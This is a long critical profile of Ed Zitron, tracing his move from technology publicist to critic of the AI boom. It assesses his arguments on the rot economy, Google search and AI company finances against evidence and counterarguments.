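# Ed Zitron: from technology publicist to critic of the AI boom

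## Who is Ed Zitron, and how did he build a career in technology publicity?

Ed Zitron (born 1986 or 1987) is a British-born publicist, writer and podcaster who runs EZPR, an American public relations firm for technology companies. He is now best known for his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, and his podcast, *Better Offline*, where he attacks the technology industry, especially its spending on generative AI, which produces text, images, video or code on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on very large amounts of text. Zitron believes AI is in a bubble that must end in a crash, because spending on AI companies and data centres far exceeds what their revenue can repay.

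Tabby Kinder of the Financial Times, in a profile excerpted by Talking Biz News, wrote that Zitron's "sneering manifestos" have won him a viral following. The Guardian's interviewer, in a piece reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, could picture him as a main character in a future film about how the AI bubble burst, without saying that it would. Others doubt his judgment. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, reviews his forecasts and remarks that many AI sceptics dismiss anyone who responds to them as a self-interested liar. Zitron himself has a commercial background in getting technology companies into the news.

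### From games magazines to EZPR

Zitron grew up in London and went to Latymer Upper School, a private school in Hammersmith, which he remembers with some bitterness. He has dyspraxia, a coordination disorder that made handwriting very hard for him. In *Living With Feeling Stupid*, a 2021 issue of his newsletter, he recalled teachers who took him for stupid and then accused him of cheating when he typed intelligent thoughts on a keyboard. He added that he had learned to use spite as fuel. This is only his account, given long after he left the school, but he presents it to readers as part of the explanation for how he works.

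Zitron studied at Aberystwyth University in Wales and spent a year as an exchange student at Pennsylvania State University. His first job was in journalism, at a London video games magazine. He then wrote for PC Zone, a British computer games magazine, until about 2008, and also wrote for Eurogamer and PC Gamer. He started working in public relations while writing for PC Zone, so he knew from experience what emails reporters receive.

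In his new trade, Zitron joined a public relations firm in New York. He seems to have disliked his early work in publicity. The notes to a 2021 podcast episode, PR After Hours' *Ed Zitron on What PR Pros Get Wrong About Media Relations*, mention a first PR job that was "a misery". In an article for The Next Web, a technology news site, published in about April 2017, he admitted that he used to cold-call reporters to pitch stories and that it made him want to vomit each time. After the New York firm, he became communications director of Hometalk, a home improvement website.

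Zitron founded EZPR in 2013. That February, The Next Web introduced him as the company's founder and described it as an east-coast firm for consumer technology start-ups. A later author note on the site lists offices in San Francisco, Boston and Portland. By 2021, according to PR After Hours, EZPR's clients included Skydio, a drone maker, and SmartNews, a news app, as well as business software and cryptocurrency companies. Zitron stayed in the business after he became a critic of the technology industry. Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech* still described him as EZPR's chief executive while promoting *Better Offline* and a book due in late 2026. Some readers see a possible conflict of interest between the two roles.

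### How media relations works

EZPR sells media relations, the part of public relations that consists of getting journalists to cover a client. If a start-up hires a publicist to promote a new app, the publicist works out which journalists might care about it and sends them a pitch, a message proposing a story. Most pitches fail because journalists don't open them or stop reading after a line. A journalist who likes the idea asks questions, perhaps tries the app or interviews the founder, and then decides what to write. The resulting coverage is valuable because the journalist was free to say no, but it may not flatter the client. Media relations clients pay for an attempt to get coverage, whereas advertisers pay for space and control the words in it.

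Zitron described the job less formally in *How I used technology to turn my ADHD into an asset*, an essay for the Daily Dot, an internet culture site. He explained that he had found a niche. "Essentially, I wrote good emails," he said. He kept a running mental list of which clients had had enough coverage and which had not, and he used his anxiety about the neglected ones to decide what to do next. He also used Twitter for work. By then he had posted more than 70,000 tweets, many of them jokes aimed at reporters, and he considered the conversations that followed a way to learn about technology.

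In a later issue of Where's Your Ed At, Zitron acknowledged that publicists cultivate journalists because a reporter who likes them will give their pitches a little more time. But he insisted that a reporter owes a friendly publicist nothing, even when the friendship is close to real.

### "Reporters hate PR people, and they should"

Zitron criticized his own trade for swamping reporters with pitches. In 2013 he estimated that a reporter received 300 to 500 emails a day and would give an opened pitch 10 to 30 seconds. Two years later, in The Next Web's *Public Relations is built on hating reality, reporters and learning* (2015), he repeated a story about a producer who got 10,000 emails a day from publicists. That figure is hearsay and hard to believe. His description of how publicists send these emails is more believable. A publicist writes one email in Word, connects it to a spreadsheet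 of addresses and presses a button, then phones reporters to ask whether they have seen it.

Zitron argued that publicists keep doing things their audience detests partly because clients cannot easily tell work from the appearance of work. He used "pretend effort" to describe the long plans that agencies write so that clients will see activity and keep paying. A mass mailing serves the same purpose, since the publicist can report sending it and collect the fee whether or not anyone replies. In his view, the trade press and professional bodies made things worse by telling young publicists how important they were and teaching them to be persistent. He wrote that one man harassed him for weeks after he posted that publicists should not telephone reporters.

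This argument got him noticed. In August 2013 Karsten Strauss interviewed him for Forbes under the headline "Reporters Hate PR People, And They Should". Adweek's *7 Takeaway Tips from the Latest Forbes 'Why Journalists Hate PR' Story* greeted the interview with a groan and pointed out that it was also a bit of a pitch for Zitron's new firm. But it gave him credit for opening by asking Strauss what he would like to write about in general, instead of offering a client. The approach got EZPR into Forbes in its first year.

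Soon afterwards he expanded on the idea in Inc. magazine. Adweek's *4 Points on the Perfect PR/Journalist Relationship* summarised his view that a good publicist is a "utility" for journalists, someone they can use as an expert on a subject, and does better to place a client in a story the reporter is already writing than to demand one about the client. In December 2014 Newsweek ran Zach Schonfeld's interview with him under the headline "The World's Most Self-Loathing PR Person".

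### The two books

Zitron put the constructive half of his complaint into *This Is How You Pitch*, a handbook for people in their first years of public relations. It came out in September 2013, a few months later than planned, and interviews and promotion continued into the next year. Bell (2014) reported in *Join Ed Zitron for a Special Author Q&A Today*, a notice on the public relations blog Spin Sucks, that he wanted to teach pitching as the core skill of the job and to save readers from becoming "a buzzword-spitting automaton that the media will hate". The review in Relevance's *Ed Zitron and the Human Element of PR* highlighted his rule that the reader determines the pitch. A reporter has to satisfy an audience, so the publicist should start from what that audience wants and know the audience well enough to play its games and use its apps. The reviewer thought the book would help beginners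 but change little for experienced publicists.

Zitron showed what this meant in practice in *PR people! Here are 5 ways to make tech reporters like you* (2013), an article written while the book was on its way. If a client describes its product as a global on-demand crowd testing solution for small businesses to categorize potential customers' engagement, the publicist should call it a way for small businesses to find out how interested their customers are. The rest of the pitch needs to cover only why the product is interesting and when it is available, all in 175 words or fewer, with no press release pasted underneath. He also wanted publicists to read a reporter's older work and know where the reporter lives. An invitation to a New York event is no use to someone in London, and an email sent at 4 p.m. on the US east coast reaches London at 9 p.m., when the recipient may have gone home.

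A companion piece the next month, *5 reasons why reporters hate your PR pitches* (2013), criticized smaller habits: writing 450 words about an update to a mobile app, putting the client's name in bold, using exclamation marks, and including canned quotations from the founder. Zitron called "consumer" a cold word for a person and admitted he used it because his clients did. He expected readers to find all this obvious, and some did, but he replied that reporters saw the same faults every day.

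Zitron's second book, *Fire Your Publicist*, came out in 2018. Its subtitle, printed in a Daily Dot author note, offers "PR and Publicity Secrets" to make readers and their businesses famous. The intended reader had thus shifted from the junior publicist to the person who might otherwise hire one. Zitron kept writing for that reader in the newsletter. In an issue titled *The Big Lies Your PR Team Tells You*, he described drafting a plan for a client with a colleague and realising that it came down to doing things so that they could pitch and get coverage. He wrote that what the industry calls strategy is mostly a lot of words to make publicists look as if they know what they are doing, because so much of what decides the outcome is beyond their control.

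### Standing in the trade

Journalists liked him. Business Insider ranked him seventh on its 2014 list of technology publicists, and his author note at The Next Web mentioned a place in the top ten. The following year Business Insider ranked him eleventh and quoted a journalist who found him the most cynical PR person they had ever met and enjoyed it: "I love the way he slaps his colleagues around in public." Another journalist praised him for pitching without being overbearing. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, later introduced him as "Twitter's favorite PR person". *Pitching*, a textbook chapter by Rodriguez, opens with Zitron's line that pitching is the bedrock of the profession.

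Zitron said that reporters had mostly voted on Business Insider's *The 50 Best Public Relations People In The Tech Industry In 2014*, but its introduction describes a looser method. The editors invited nominations from reporters and analysts, asked companies to put forward their own publicists, and drew on their own experience. A high ranking is good evidence that reporters found someone pleasant and useful to deal with, but much weaker evidence of what clients got for their money.

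The trade press raised a similar objection within days. Shah (2014), in *Moving Silicon Valley PR Beyond Media Relations*, accepted that the method made sense for a list of people who help journalists, but thought it damaging to define good publicists by their media relationships alone. Shah argued that media relations budgets had stagnated and that the most influential jobs involved far more than media relations. The growth was in content marketing, where a company publishes its own articles and videos to attract customers.

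Zitron answered almost a year later, in the August 2015 article for The Next Web. He quoted Shah's article a paragraph at a time and responded to each, calling the passage on budgets "a complete and utter lie". He wrote that publicists get no lucrative budgets, and that he knew this from dealing with large companies and venture capitalists and from talking to others. He conceded that some people in the industry plan big campaigns that take real organisation, but said that start-ups pay for coverage. In his opinion, publicists talked media relations down because it is difficult and because content marketing gives them something else to sell. The two hardly disagreed about what start-ups want, since Shah had also said that the demand came from clients. But Zitron had only his own experience as evidence against Shah's claim about where the industry's money was going, which is weak support for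 calling it a lie.

He did it again in November, after David Oates wrote in Bulldog Reporter, a trade site, that media relations was dying and that publicists should celebrate. Writing again in The Next Web (2015), Zitron made the fair point that Bulldog Reporter sells a database of journalists to pitch. He also mocked Oates for holding a professional accreditation with a $385 examination fee, which had no bearing on whether Oates was right. Zitron half admitted that this was an ad hominem attack.

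Much of Zitron's later style and subject matter already appears in these articles. Publicists usually stay out of sight, but he quarrelled in public under his own name and swore a lot. He also criticised himself, telling readers in 2015 that he had paid to enter industry awards and had "no soul". His targets were starting to widen too. In the Daily Dot essay, from about the time of Apple's 2014 Yosemite software, he called himself the first to point out the vapidity of start-ups and the cult of the founder's personality, although start-ups and their founders paid him. Kinder's profile, a decade later, mentions a 13,000-word newsletter issue on the "era of the business idiot", about companies run by greedy fools who have risen through a broken system. Publicists who pad out plans to keep clients paying are junior members of the same class.

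## How did his newsletter and podcast find a large audience?

Zitron's first podcast was *The Scumbag*, a satirical show about the darker corners of the internet, which he and the podcaster Felix Biederman made for two seasons from 2016 to 2018. During the pandemic he bought an expensive microphone for no particular reason, as he told Hickey in *Ed Zitron on the Rot Economy*, an interview for the newsletter Numlock News. He later hosted *15 Minutes in Hell*, a series of quarter-hour interviews, which he dropped after a while but valued as practice.

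He started *Where's Your Ed At* in 2020, alongside his job at EZPR. It once had only 300 subscribers, according to Guy Kawasaki's podcast *Remarkable People*.

### Why bosses wanted people back in the office

Zitron had already appeared in magazines as a critic of public relations when he took up a broader subject, remote work. In July 2021, when many employers were trying to bring staff back to the office after the first year of the pandemic, The Atlantic published his article "Why Managers Fear a Remote-Work Future". He argued that executives and middle managers insisted on the office because remote work might make their own jobs obsolete. A manager who mostly supervises and attends meetings looks busy in an office, but if the team does just as well from home, people may question whether the manager is needed.

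He wrote several more articles on the subject over the next year or so. In September 2022 he told Vanity Fair that a lot of "extremely performative work" was having a midlife crisis. He had made much the same complaint about publicists' "pretend effort", but this one could interest more readers because far more people have a boss than a publicist. It was also a claim about other people's motives, which are hard to check. An employer might want staff in the office for practical reasons, such as training new recruits.

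### The rot economy

In February 2023, Zitron argued in *The Rot Economy*, a newsletter issue that went viral, that investors now cared only whether a business was growing, not whether it was good. He said this one change had caused the fight over offices, the mass layoffs at technology companies, the cryptocurrency boom and the decline of Google's search results.

Zitron used "growth" to mean more revenue, a higher valuation and a larger market share, whether or not the company makes a profit or a decent product. His main example was Meta, which owns Facebook. Its shares had fallen while it was spending heavily on the metaverse, a planned virtual world. Then Mark Zuckerberg fired 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", and the shares rose by more than 10%, although the metaverse division had lost $13.7 billion. Venture capitalists, who fund young companies, have a similar incentive.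 They make money by selling their stakes to a bigger company or on the stock market, so a start-up has to look valuable to the next buyer. Adam Neumann, for example, got fresh backing for a property start-up after the valuation of WeWork, his office-rental company, had fallen from $47 billion to $2.9 billion.

Managers then do what investors reward. They hire in bulk when demand rises and fire in bulk when it falls, and investors don't punish them for either. They also try to get more money out of existing customers, which starts to make products worse. Zitron wrote that Google now gives the answer most profitable to itself instead of the best one, so people add "Reddit" to their searches to find something a person wrote.

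Later events have weakened some of his examples. He wrote that Uber might never make a profit, but it made its first annual operating profit that same year. He also hadn't explained why customers wouldn't leave a product that gets worse. Zitron addressed this a year later, when he told Hickey that the big companies had bought up or shut out their competition. Google, for instance, pays Apple billions of dollars a year to remain the iPhone's search engine. He also had to explain why things had got worse lately, since investors liked growth in 2005 too. On Remarkable People he said that technology companies had found no huge new market since the smartphone and had become desperate.

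### How it differs from enshittification

Readers often compare the rot economy with "enshittification", a word coined by Cory Doctorow, a novelist and internet activist. The American Dialect Society made it the word of the year for 2023. It describes how platforms get worse. Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) explains that platforms are basically middlemen. Facebook stands between its users and advertisers, and Amazon between shoppers and merchants.

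Doctorow's *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024) describes how platforms decay in stages. A platform is good to its users until they are locked in, then treats them badly to benefit its business customers. Next it treats those businesses badly too and keeps the value for itself. Finally, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the platform dies.

Zitron and Doctorow agree about the symptoms, and Zitron uses Doctorow's word, "enshittification". But Doctorow puts more weight on the loss of constraints on companies. His book blames limited competition, captured regulators and workers with less power, according to Publishers Weekly's *Enshittification*. Zitron puts more weight on investor pressure, which can affect any company, whether or not it is a middleman. His December 2024 essay *Never Forgive Them* includes the speaker maker Sonos, which removed features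 when it redesigned its app. In the essay, he attributed the decline to a series of decisions made to meet short-term financial needs, not to a grand plan.

The difference matters most for the remedy. If Doctorow is right, more competition and tougher regulators could improve products even if investors stay just as greedy. Zitron wrote in 2023 that the cycle would continue until major investors changed how they treat companies, and a new competitor would presumably answer to the same investors. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since a company needs both a motive to make its product worse and the freedom to get away with it. Doctorow's is more precise because he specifies who loses at each stage.

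### Better Offline

In late 2023 Cool Zone Media, a podcast company within the American radio group iHeart, asked Zitron to make a weekly technology show. Its founders had been looking for a show with the voice of his newsletter. *Better Offline* launched in early 2024 and mixed interviews with scripted monologues. An early episode was about the rot economy, and another reviewed Apple's Vision Pro headset, which he had bought with his own money. Newsletter issues often became episodes.

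Zitron told Hickey that running a public relations firm had shown him how founders build and describe their products and how journalists decide to cover them. He also said that he loved technology, which set him apart from critics who think all of it is bad.

In March 2024, Zitron said on another podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, that people like his show partly because he is "pissed off". In the transcript, published by The Nation as *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024), he also says he had struggled to explain how low interest rates fed the technology boom, whereas anyone could understand "They gave Google Search to an ads guy". A month later he expanded that line into his most famous article.

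### The man who killed Google Search

Zitron published *The Man Who Killed Google Search* on 23 April 2024. He based it on emails that had come out in the US Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google.

The emails show that in early February 2019, Google's advertising side feared search revenue would miss its quarterly target. It called a "code yellow", an internal emergency in which staff drop other work. One worry was that the number of searches was growing too slowly. Google can show adverts with each search, so more searches generally mean more money. But people may also search more when the results are poor, because their first search didn't answer their question.

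Shashi Thakur, an engineering executive on the search team, warned that the team could not fine-tune growth without "hacking engagement", or tricking people into spending longer on the site. Nick Fox, another search executive, guessed that such requests were the new reality of their jobs. Ben Gomes, the head of search, replied that search was "getting too close to the money". When the emergency ended in March, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, complained that queries were still weak. Gomes drafted a reply saying that he could easily increase queries in ways that harmed users, such as turning off spelling correction, and that he was "deeply deeply uncomfortable with this". In June 2020 Google put Raghavan in charge of search and moved Gomes to education.

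Zitron cast Gomes as the hero, who had helped to build Google's search engine since 1999 and lost his job for defending it, and Raghavan as the villain, a "computer scientist class traitor" who had let managers ruin it. He also held Raghavan responsible for the decline of Yahoo's search engine between 2005 and 2012. That charge is weak, because Raghavan ran research and development there, and Yahoo's chief executive was the one who handed its searches over to Microsoft. Zitron also called Raghavan a management consultant, then admitted that as far as he could tell Raghavan had never been one.

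He told his readers about a more important mistake of his own. He had said on Tech Won't Save Us that Gomes called the code yellow to warn that advertising was interfering with search, but the advertising side had called it.

The emails are good evidence that advertising executives pressured Google's search team and that Gomes hated it, but much weaker evidence that Google then made its results worse. Zitron based that claim mainly on a March 2019 update to Google's ranking system, after which some sites that Google had previously pushed down got more traffic. He suggested that Google had undone its spam protections to raise revenue, but said he was guessing.

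The article spread quickly. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported that everyone in the search business was talking about it. The next day, Doctorow wrote in *The specific process by which Google enshittified its search* (2024) that Zitron had Raghavan "bang to rights". The Spanish newspaper El País covered the story in May. Some of the specialists quoted by Search Engine Roundtable liked the piece but were warier. One called it extremely biased but fascinating, and another thought there were probably several villains.

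### Google's answer, and a better objection

Google sent its response to Search Engine Roundtable within two days. It called the claim about the March 2019 update "baseless speculation" and said that its advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results. It also quoted Gomes's trial testimony that turning off spelling correction was something "we would never do", and that the only way to increase queries was to do a better job with search.

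Zitron replied in *In Response To Google* that executives could influence search even if the advertising software did not, which is fair. He also cited an analysis by Sistrix, which makes tools for tracking search rankings, that found 75% of the sites that gained from the update had lost ground in earlier ones. That is consistent with a reversal, but Google might also have been correcting updates that had hit the wrong sites. A trade journalist whom Zitron quoted to support his case thought a true reversal was "highly unlikely".

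He also cited a 2019 email in which Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, asked whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback". But Dischler was writing to the head of Chrome, Google's browser, and one of his suggestions concerned the spacing on Chrome's new-tab page. The email is further evidence of pressure from advertising, but it doesn't show that anyone weakened the spam protections. Google gave no data that would settle the matter. In Pixel Envy's *The Utility of Google Search Was Sacrificed for Ad Growth*, Nick Heer sensibly cautioned that the released emails were only a sample, so the picture they gave was incomplete and possibly wrong.

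Dan Luu, who worked at Google in 2013, has a more serious objection. He agrees that Google's search has real problems and that the company increasingly put revenue ahead of users. But he says people inside Google had been fighting over this for years, with many on each side. In 2013 a search engineer explained to him how adverts would come to look like ordinary results. Some colleagues would block an obvious change, so Google would make small changes over several years, each earning more money and hard to oppose. Luu says this happened as the engineer predicted, and would have happened whoever ran search. Zitron's article instead treats the less conspicuous advert labels of 2019 and 2020 as a consequence of the code yellow.

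An engineer who worked on Google's search from 2019 to 2023 gave a different explanation in a comment reproduced in a blog round-up with the same title as Zitron's article, *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024). The engineer agreed that Gomes's removal had upset many veterans, but thought the bigger loss was probably Amit Singhal, who led search until 2016 and wanted to limit machine learning so that engineers could still understand how the system ranked pages. The engineer also reported finding an error that had been reordering the top results for 15% of queries since 2015. The comment is anonymous and partly hearsay, but if it is right, some of the damage was done well before the code yellow.

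In October 2024 Google made Raghavan its chief technologist, a title that Zitron dismissed as ceremonial in *Requiem for Raghavan*. Nothing suggests that Zitron's earlier article caused the move. Nick Fox, who had told Gomes about the new reality of their jobs, succeeded Raghavan. If Zitron reads the emails correctly, Google replaced Raghavan with someone who accepted the same priorities, which the rot economy explains better than one bad executive does.

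### Subscribers, listeners and a third book

*Where's Your Ed At* had more than 50,000 subscribers by February 2025 and, according to Remarkable People, more than 60,000 later that year. *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back* (Roush, 2025) excerpts a Financial Times profile that put the figure at more than 75,000 in September. *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust* (Rose, 2026), a Guardian interview, gave the latest count, more than 80,000, in January 2026. By then AI was his main subject. There are no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so it is hard to say how many readers came for his writing about Google and how many for his writing about AI. In early 2023 the newsletter was free and he invited readers to send a few dollars if they liked it, but he has since added a paid edition.

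The podcast's audience is harder to measure, because iHeart would not give the Financial Times his listener numbers. Esquire, Vulture and The Information all named *Better Offline* among the best podcasts of 2024, according to Multitude. In 2026 he appeared on CNBC, MS NOW and the BBC to talk about the finances of the AI boom. His following may be smaller among people who write software. Luu guesses that Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about using AI and avoids clickbait, has more readers in that group.

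Zitron's third book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, is about how the big technology companies became stagnant and why start-ups should challenge them. Multitude said Penguin Random House would publish it late in 2026. As of early December there was no sign that it had come out.

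## Why did he turn against generative AI, and what does he argue?

Zitron came late to AI, as he admitted in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter. He had been writing about it for "the best part of three years". Before that, he was still working out what the newsletter, which began as a hobby, was meant to cover.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days. Zitron wrote about the affair in the Scientific American article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. The non-profit that controlled OpenAI aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, in a way that benefited everyone. Zitron called that goal noble, but he was angry that Microsoft and rich investors had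 got their way over the board, which he took as a victory for the rot economy.

He also raised the finances of AI. OpenAI was heading for more than $1 billion of revenue that year but wasn't clearly profitable, probably because of its computing bills. And most of Microsoft's $10 billion investment consisted of credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. Both points later became central to his case. In 2023, though, he mainly complained about who controlled AI and hardly questioned whether it worked.

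### "Peak AI"

That changed within months. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, Zitron dated his first warning to February 2024, when he wrote that generative AI had no killer apps and could not justify its valuations. He made a fuller case in March in *Have We Reached Peak AI?*, which starts from a Wall Street Journal interview in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, could not say whether the company had trained its video generator on YouTube videos. He watched several more interviews with Murati and Altman and noticed how often they talked about what the product would "eventually" do. As a publicist who helps founders describe their products, Zitron was well placed to notice this, but vague answers from executives don't prove that a product is bad.

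He looked for customers who had gained from AI and found few. Salesforce, which sells business software, did not expect much revenue from its AI products that year. The professional services firm KPMG had bought 47,000 discounted subscriptions to Microsoft's AI assistant without measuring how its staff benefited. He allowed one exception, the payments company Klarna, which estimated that its support chatbot would improve profits by $40 million in 2024. He also wrote that in the past year he had met only one person who used ChatGPT, a writer who wanted synonyms. That was a poor sample, since ChatGPT reached 300 million weekly users during 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

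Zitron thought the technology's faults were permanent. Language models sometimes produce confident but false statements, known as hallucinations. He argued that nobody could fix this, because a model only makes a best guess from its training data and doesn't know anything. He wrote that progress had "unquestionably slowed" and that AI had three quarters to prove itself "before the apocalypse comes". By that he meant a collapse in technology companies' revenue, with acres of data centres standing unused.

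### The next thing to sell

*The Rot-Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2024), published that June, used his idea of the rot economy to explain why some of the world's richest companies would spend so much on generative AI, which he thought mediocre. Investors still demanded growth, he argued, but the huge new markets had run out. Technology companies wanted another business like Amazon's cloud service, which was on course for $600 million of revenue in 2010 and brought in $24 billion in the first three months of 2024. They promoted cryptocurrency and then the metaverse, but he thought both had failed to deliver.

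Companies could then present generative AI to investors as the next big thing because it had, in Zitron's words, "the hint of utility, the scent of a product".

He added figures on the end of growth to a version for the business site Sherwood News, headlined *Tech’s biggest businesses have stopped growing. AI can’t solve that for them*. Since 2021, visits to Facebook's website had fallen by 27.7%, to Amazon's by 11.6% and to Google's by 5.3%. He acknowledged that these counts left out people using apps. A bigger problem is that fewer visits don't mean lower sales. Luu points out that Microsoft's revenue grew by 15% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, which suggests that it hasn't run out of ways to grow.

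By the summer of 2024, Zitron's argument had its basic form. Generative AI costs a lot to run. Customers get little from it, so they won't pay much more than they do now. Models have nearly stopped improving, so they won't become much more useful or reliable. Revenue therefore can't repay the investment, and when investors realise this, they will stop funding the industry and it will crash. The conclusion follows reasonably well if all of that is true. But a company can lose money for years and still do well if its product gets better or cheaper to run, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that models have nearly stopped improving.

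Zitron was still mocking evidence of improvement two years later. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, the 8 June 2026 issue of Where's Your Ed At, he compared AI to a giant metal spider that costs $1 million, burns $40,000 of fuel per use and sometimes punches a hole in the fridge when sent for a drink. The spider's admirers cite a study showing that it can now complete longer tasks 50% of the time. METR, an independent evaluator, does measure AI by the length of task that models complete half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on new, harder tasks, by November 2026, as METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). A 50% success rate would be terrible for a household machine, but it is much more useful in programming, where someone can often test the result and try again, although each attempt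 costs money.

In the August manifesto, Zitron conceded that language models can speed up small, manageable pieces of work, and wrote that they had helped him read crash logs and install a Minecraft modification. He now objects mostly to the price, which he calls "inexcusable" for what people get.

### What does a $200 subscription cost OpenAI?

Most of the running cost is inference, the computing that answers users' requests after a model is trained. Zitron explained how inference differs from training in *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*, a WNYC Studios interview about the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had to work with weaker chips, found creative ways around their limits and published its methods, which he accepted were "all for real". So he knew that engineers could find more efficient ways to build and run models.

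Zitron made his main argument about prices in a September 2024 essay, which Bostock (2024) quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter in *The Subprime AI Crisis*. He suggested that nearly the whole technology industry had come to rely on AI that big companies were selling at a steep discount, and that these companies would eventually have to raise prices. Even business customers with money to spend would then be unable to justify the expense. The title refers to the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis, many of which began with low payments that later jumped.

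His best-known kind of evidence concerns subscribers whose usage is worth far more than they pay. He found users of a $200-a-month OpenAI plan who got $1,000 to $2,000 worth of usage in a week, which would be roughly $4,300 to $8,700 over an average month. He also reported that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, ran long coding tasks until it hit the limits of the $200 plans from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It got $14,000 worth of usage from OpenAI's plan and $8,000 from Anthropic's.

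These amounts are what the same usage would cost at list price, not what OpenAI spends to serve it. Companies pay list price when OpenAI bills them by the token, a small chunk of text. If serving the usage costs half the list price, the heaviest of those users costs OpenAI about $4,350 a month and pays $200. But if a light user costs $20 a month to serve, OpenAI keeps $180, and about 23 light users make up for the heavy one. Nobody outside the company knows the real mix of users, so the example shows that OpenAI loses money on some subscribers, but not whether it loses money on the plan.

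Altman answered that question in January 2025, soon after the plan's launch, when he posted that OpenAI was losing money on it because people used it much more than expected, Fortune reported. The plan had too few light users at that point, but OpenAI may have changed its limits or cut its costs since then.

Zitron's claim that AI has been too cheap is better supported. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) made a similar argument in March, comparing today's prices with Amazon's early discounts and free shipping. It predicted that the cost of AI would keep falling, but argued that customers' total spending would have to rise for AI companies to make a profit. This also helps clarify Zitron's claim that AI's costs "have only ever increased". The price of a given amount of AI can fall while the total bill rises, because people use far more of it.

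In Where's Your Ed At he argued that his prediction was coming true. OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their business customers to billing by the token in early 2026, and within months some of those customers were complaining. Uber used up its annual token budget in one quarter and then capped spending at $1,500 a month for each employee. Brex, a financial technology company, limited its engineers to $500 a week. Zitron read these limits as signs that revenue growth was slowing. They do show that managers have started to ask what they are getting for the money. But Uber has hardly given up on AI, since its cap still lets each employee spend up to $18,000 a year.

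### GPT-5 as a test case

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates OpenAI's gross margin across all its products. It draws on press reports and public statements and covers the four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion. Inference, including for free users, cost about $4 billion. That left $2 billion, a gross margin of about 30%, whereas software companies usually keep 60% to 80%.

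Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all the revenue left after computing costs. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch, more than twice what the model brought in above its computing costs before OpenAI replaced it. OpenAI couldn't recover that money by selling GPT-5 for longer, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

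GPT-5 earned more than it cost to run, but not enough to cover its development. This counts against Zitron's statement that AI services "cost too much to run", at least at OpenAI in late 2025, but supports his more general point that the companies lose money. Sevilla and colleagues are more hopeful than he is, partly because research for one model also helps with the next. They mention Uber, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year. The estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI discloses that it does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the most important question for the labs is whether revenue will outgrow the cost of staying ahead of competitors.

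### Debt, and money that goes round in a circle

Zitron was meanwhile shifting his attention from the product to the people who finance it. In April 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's failure alone would badly damage its suppliers, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. A year later, Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing* recalled that warning and added that OpenAI had since signed deals with Google, Amazon and others, so more companies now depended on it.

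*AI Is Slowing Down* contains his most detailed calculations. It starts with 190 gigawatts of planned data centres, measured by the power they would draw. About 140 gigawatts would run the computers, and the rest would go to cooling and other overheads. At $12.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing, the owners would have to collect $1.75 trillion a year in rent. If they built only half, they would still need $875 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, which he believes account for at least 70% of demand for AI computing, project revenue of $184 billion and $174 billion in 2029. Even if both met their targets and spent all their revenue on computing, they would cover only about two-fifths of the $875 billion.

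In the same passage, he made a mistake that weakened his own case. He quoted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that a gigawatt of data centre costs $80 billion to $100 billion, and concluded that 190 gigawatts would cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. The correct range is $15 trillion to $19 trillion.

A more serious problem with his argument is that companies can cancel planned data centres, and then they don't need revenue to pay for them. Zitron answers that cancelling would also do damage. By his count, suppliers such as Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave are relying on $1.1 trillion of computing that customers have promised to buy but haven't yet received. That is a good reason to expect trouble if AI revenue disappoints, but it doesn't show that it will.

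Debt makes a disappointment more dangerous because lenders must be repaid on a fixed date. In *The More You Buy, The More You Lose*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Zitron put the debt of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $557 billion, up from about $250 billion in March 2022. He also cited a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of another $1.35 trillion that doesn't appear on their balance sheets, much of it for equipment and buildings not yet delivered. He conceded that leaving out leases that haven't started is normal accounting. A forecast quoted by INET, an economics research institute, suggests that any squeeze may come later than his tone implies. According to the forecast, big technology companies' own cash and the markets for high-quality bonds could probably cover the roughly $700 billion that data centres need in 2026, but the $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 would be too much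 for those markets as they are now.

Suppliers also fund their own customers, an arrangement called circular financing. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which wants to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also buys computing power from Oracle, which buys chips from Nvidia. Nvidia owns about 5% of CoreWeave and also sells it chips, as INET explains. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. Investors may take this as proof of strong demand, although nobody outside the circle has bought anything.

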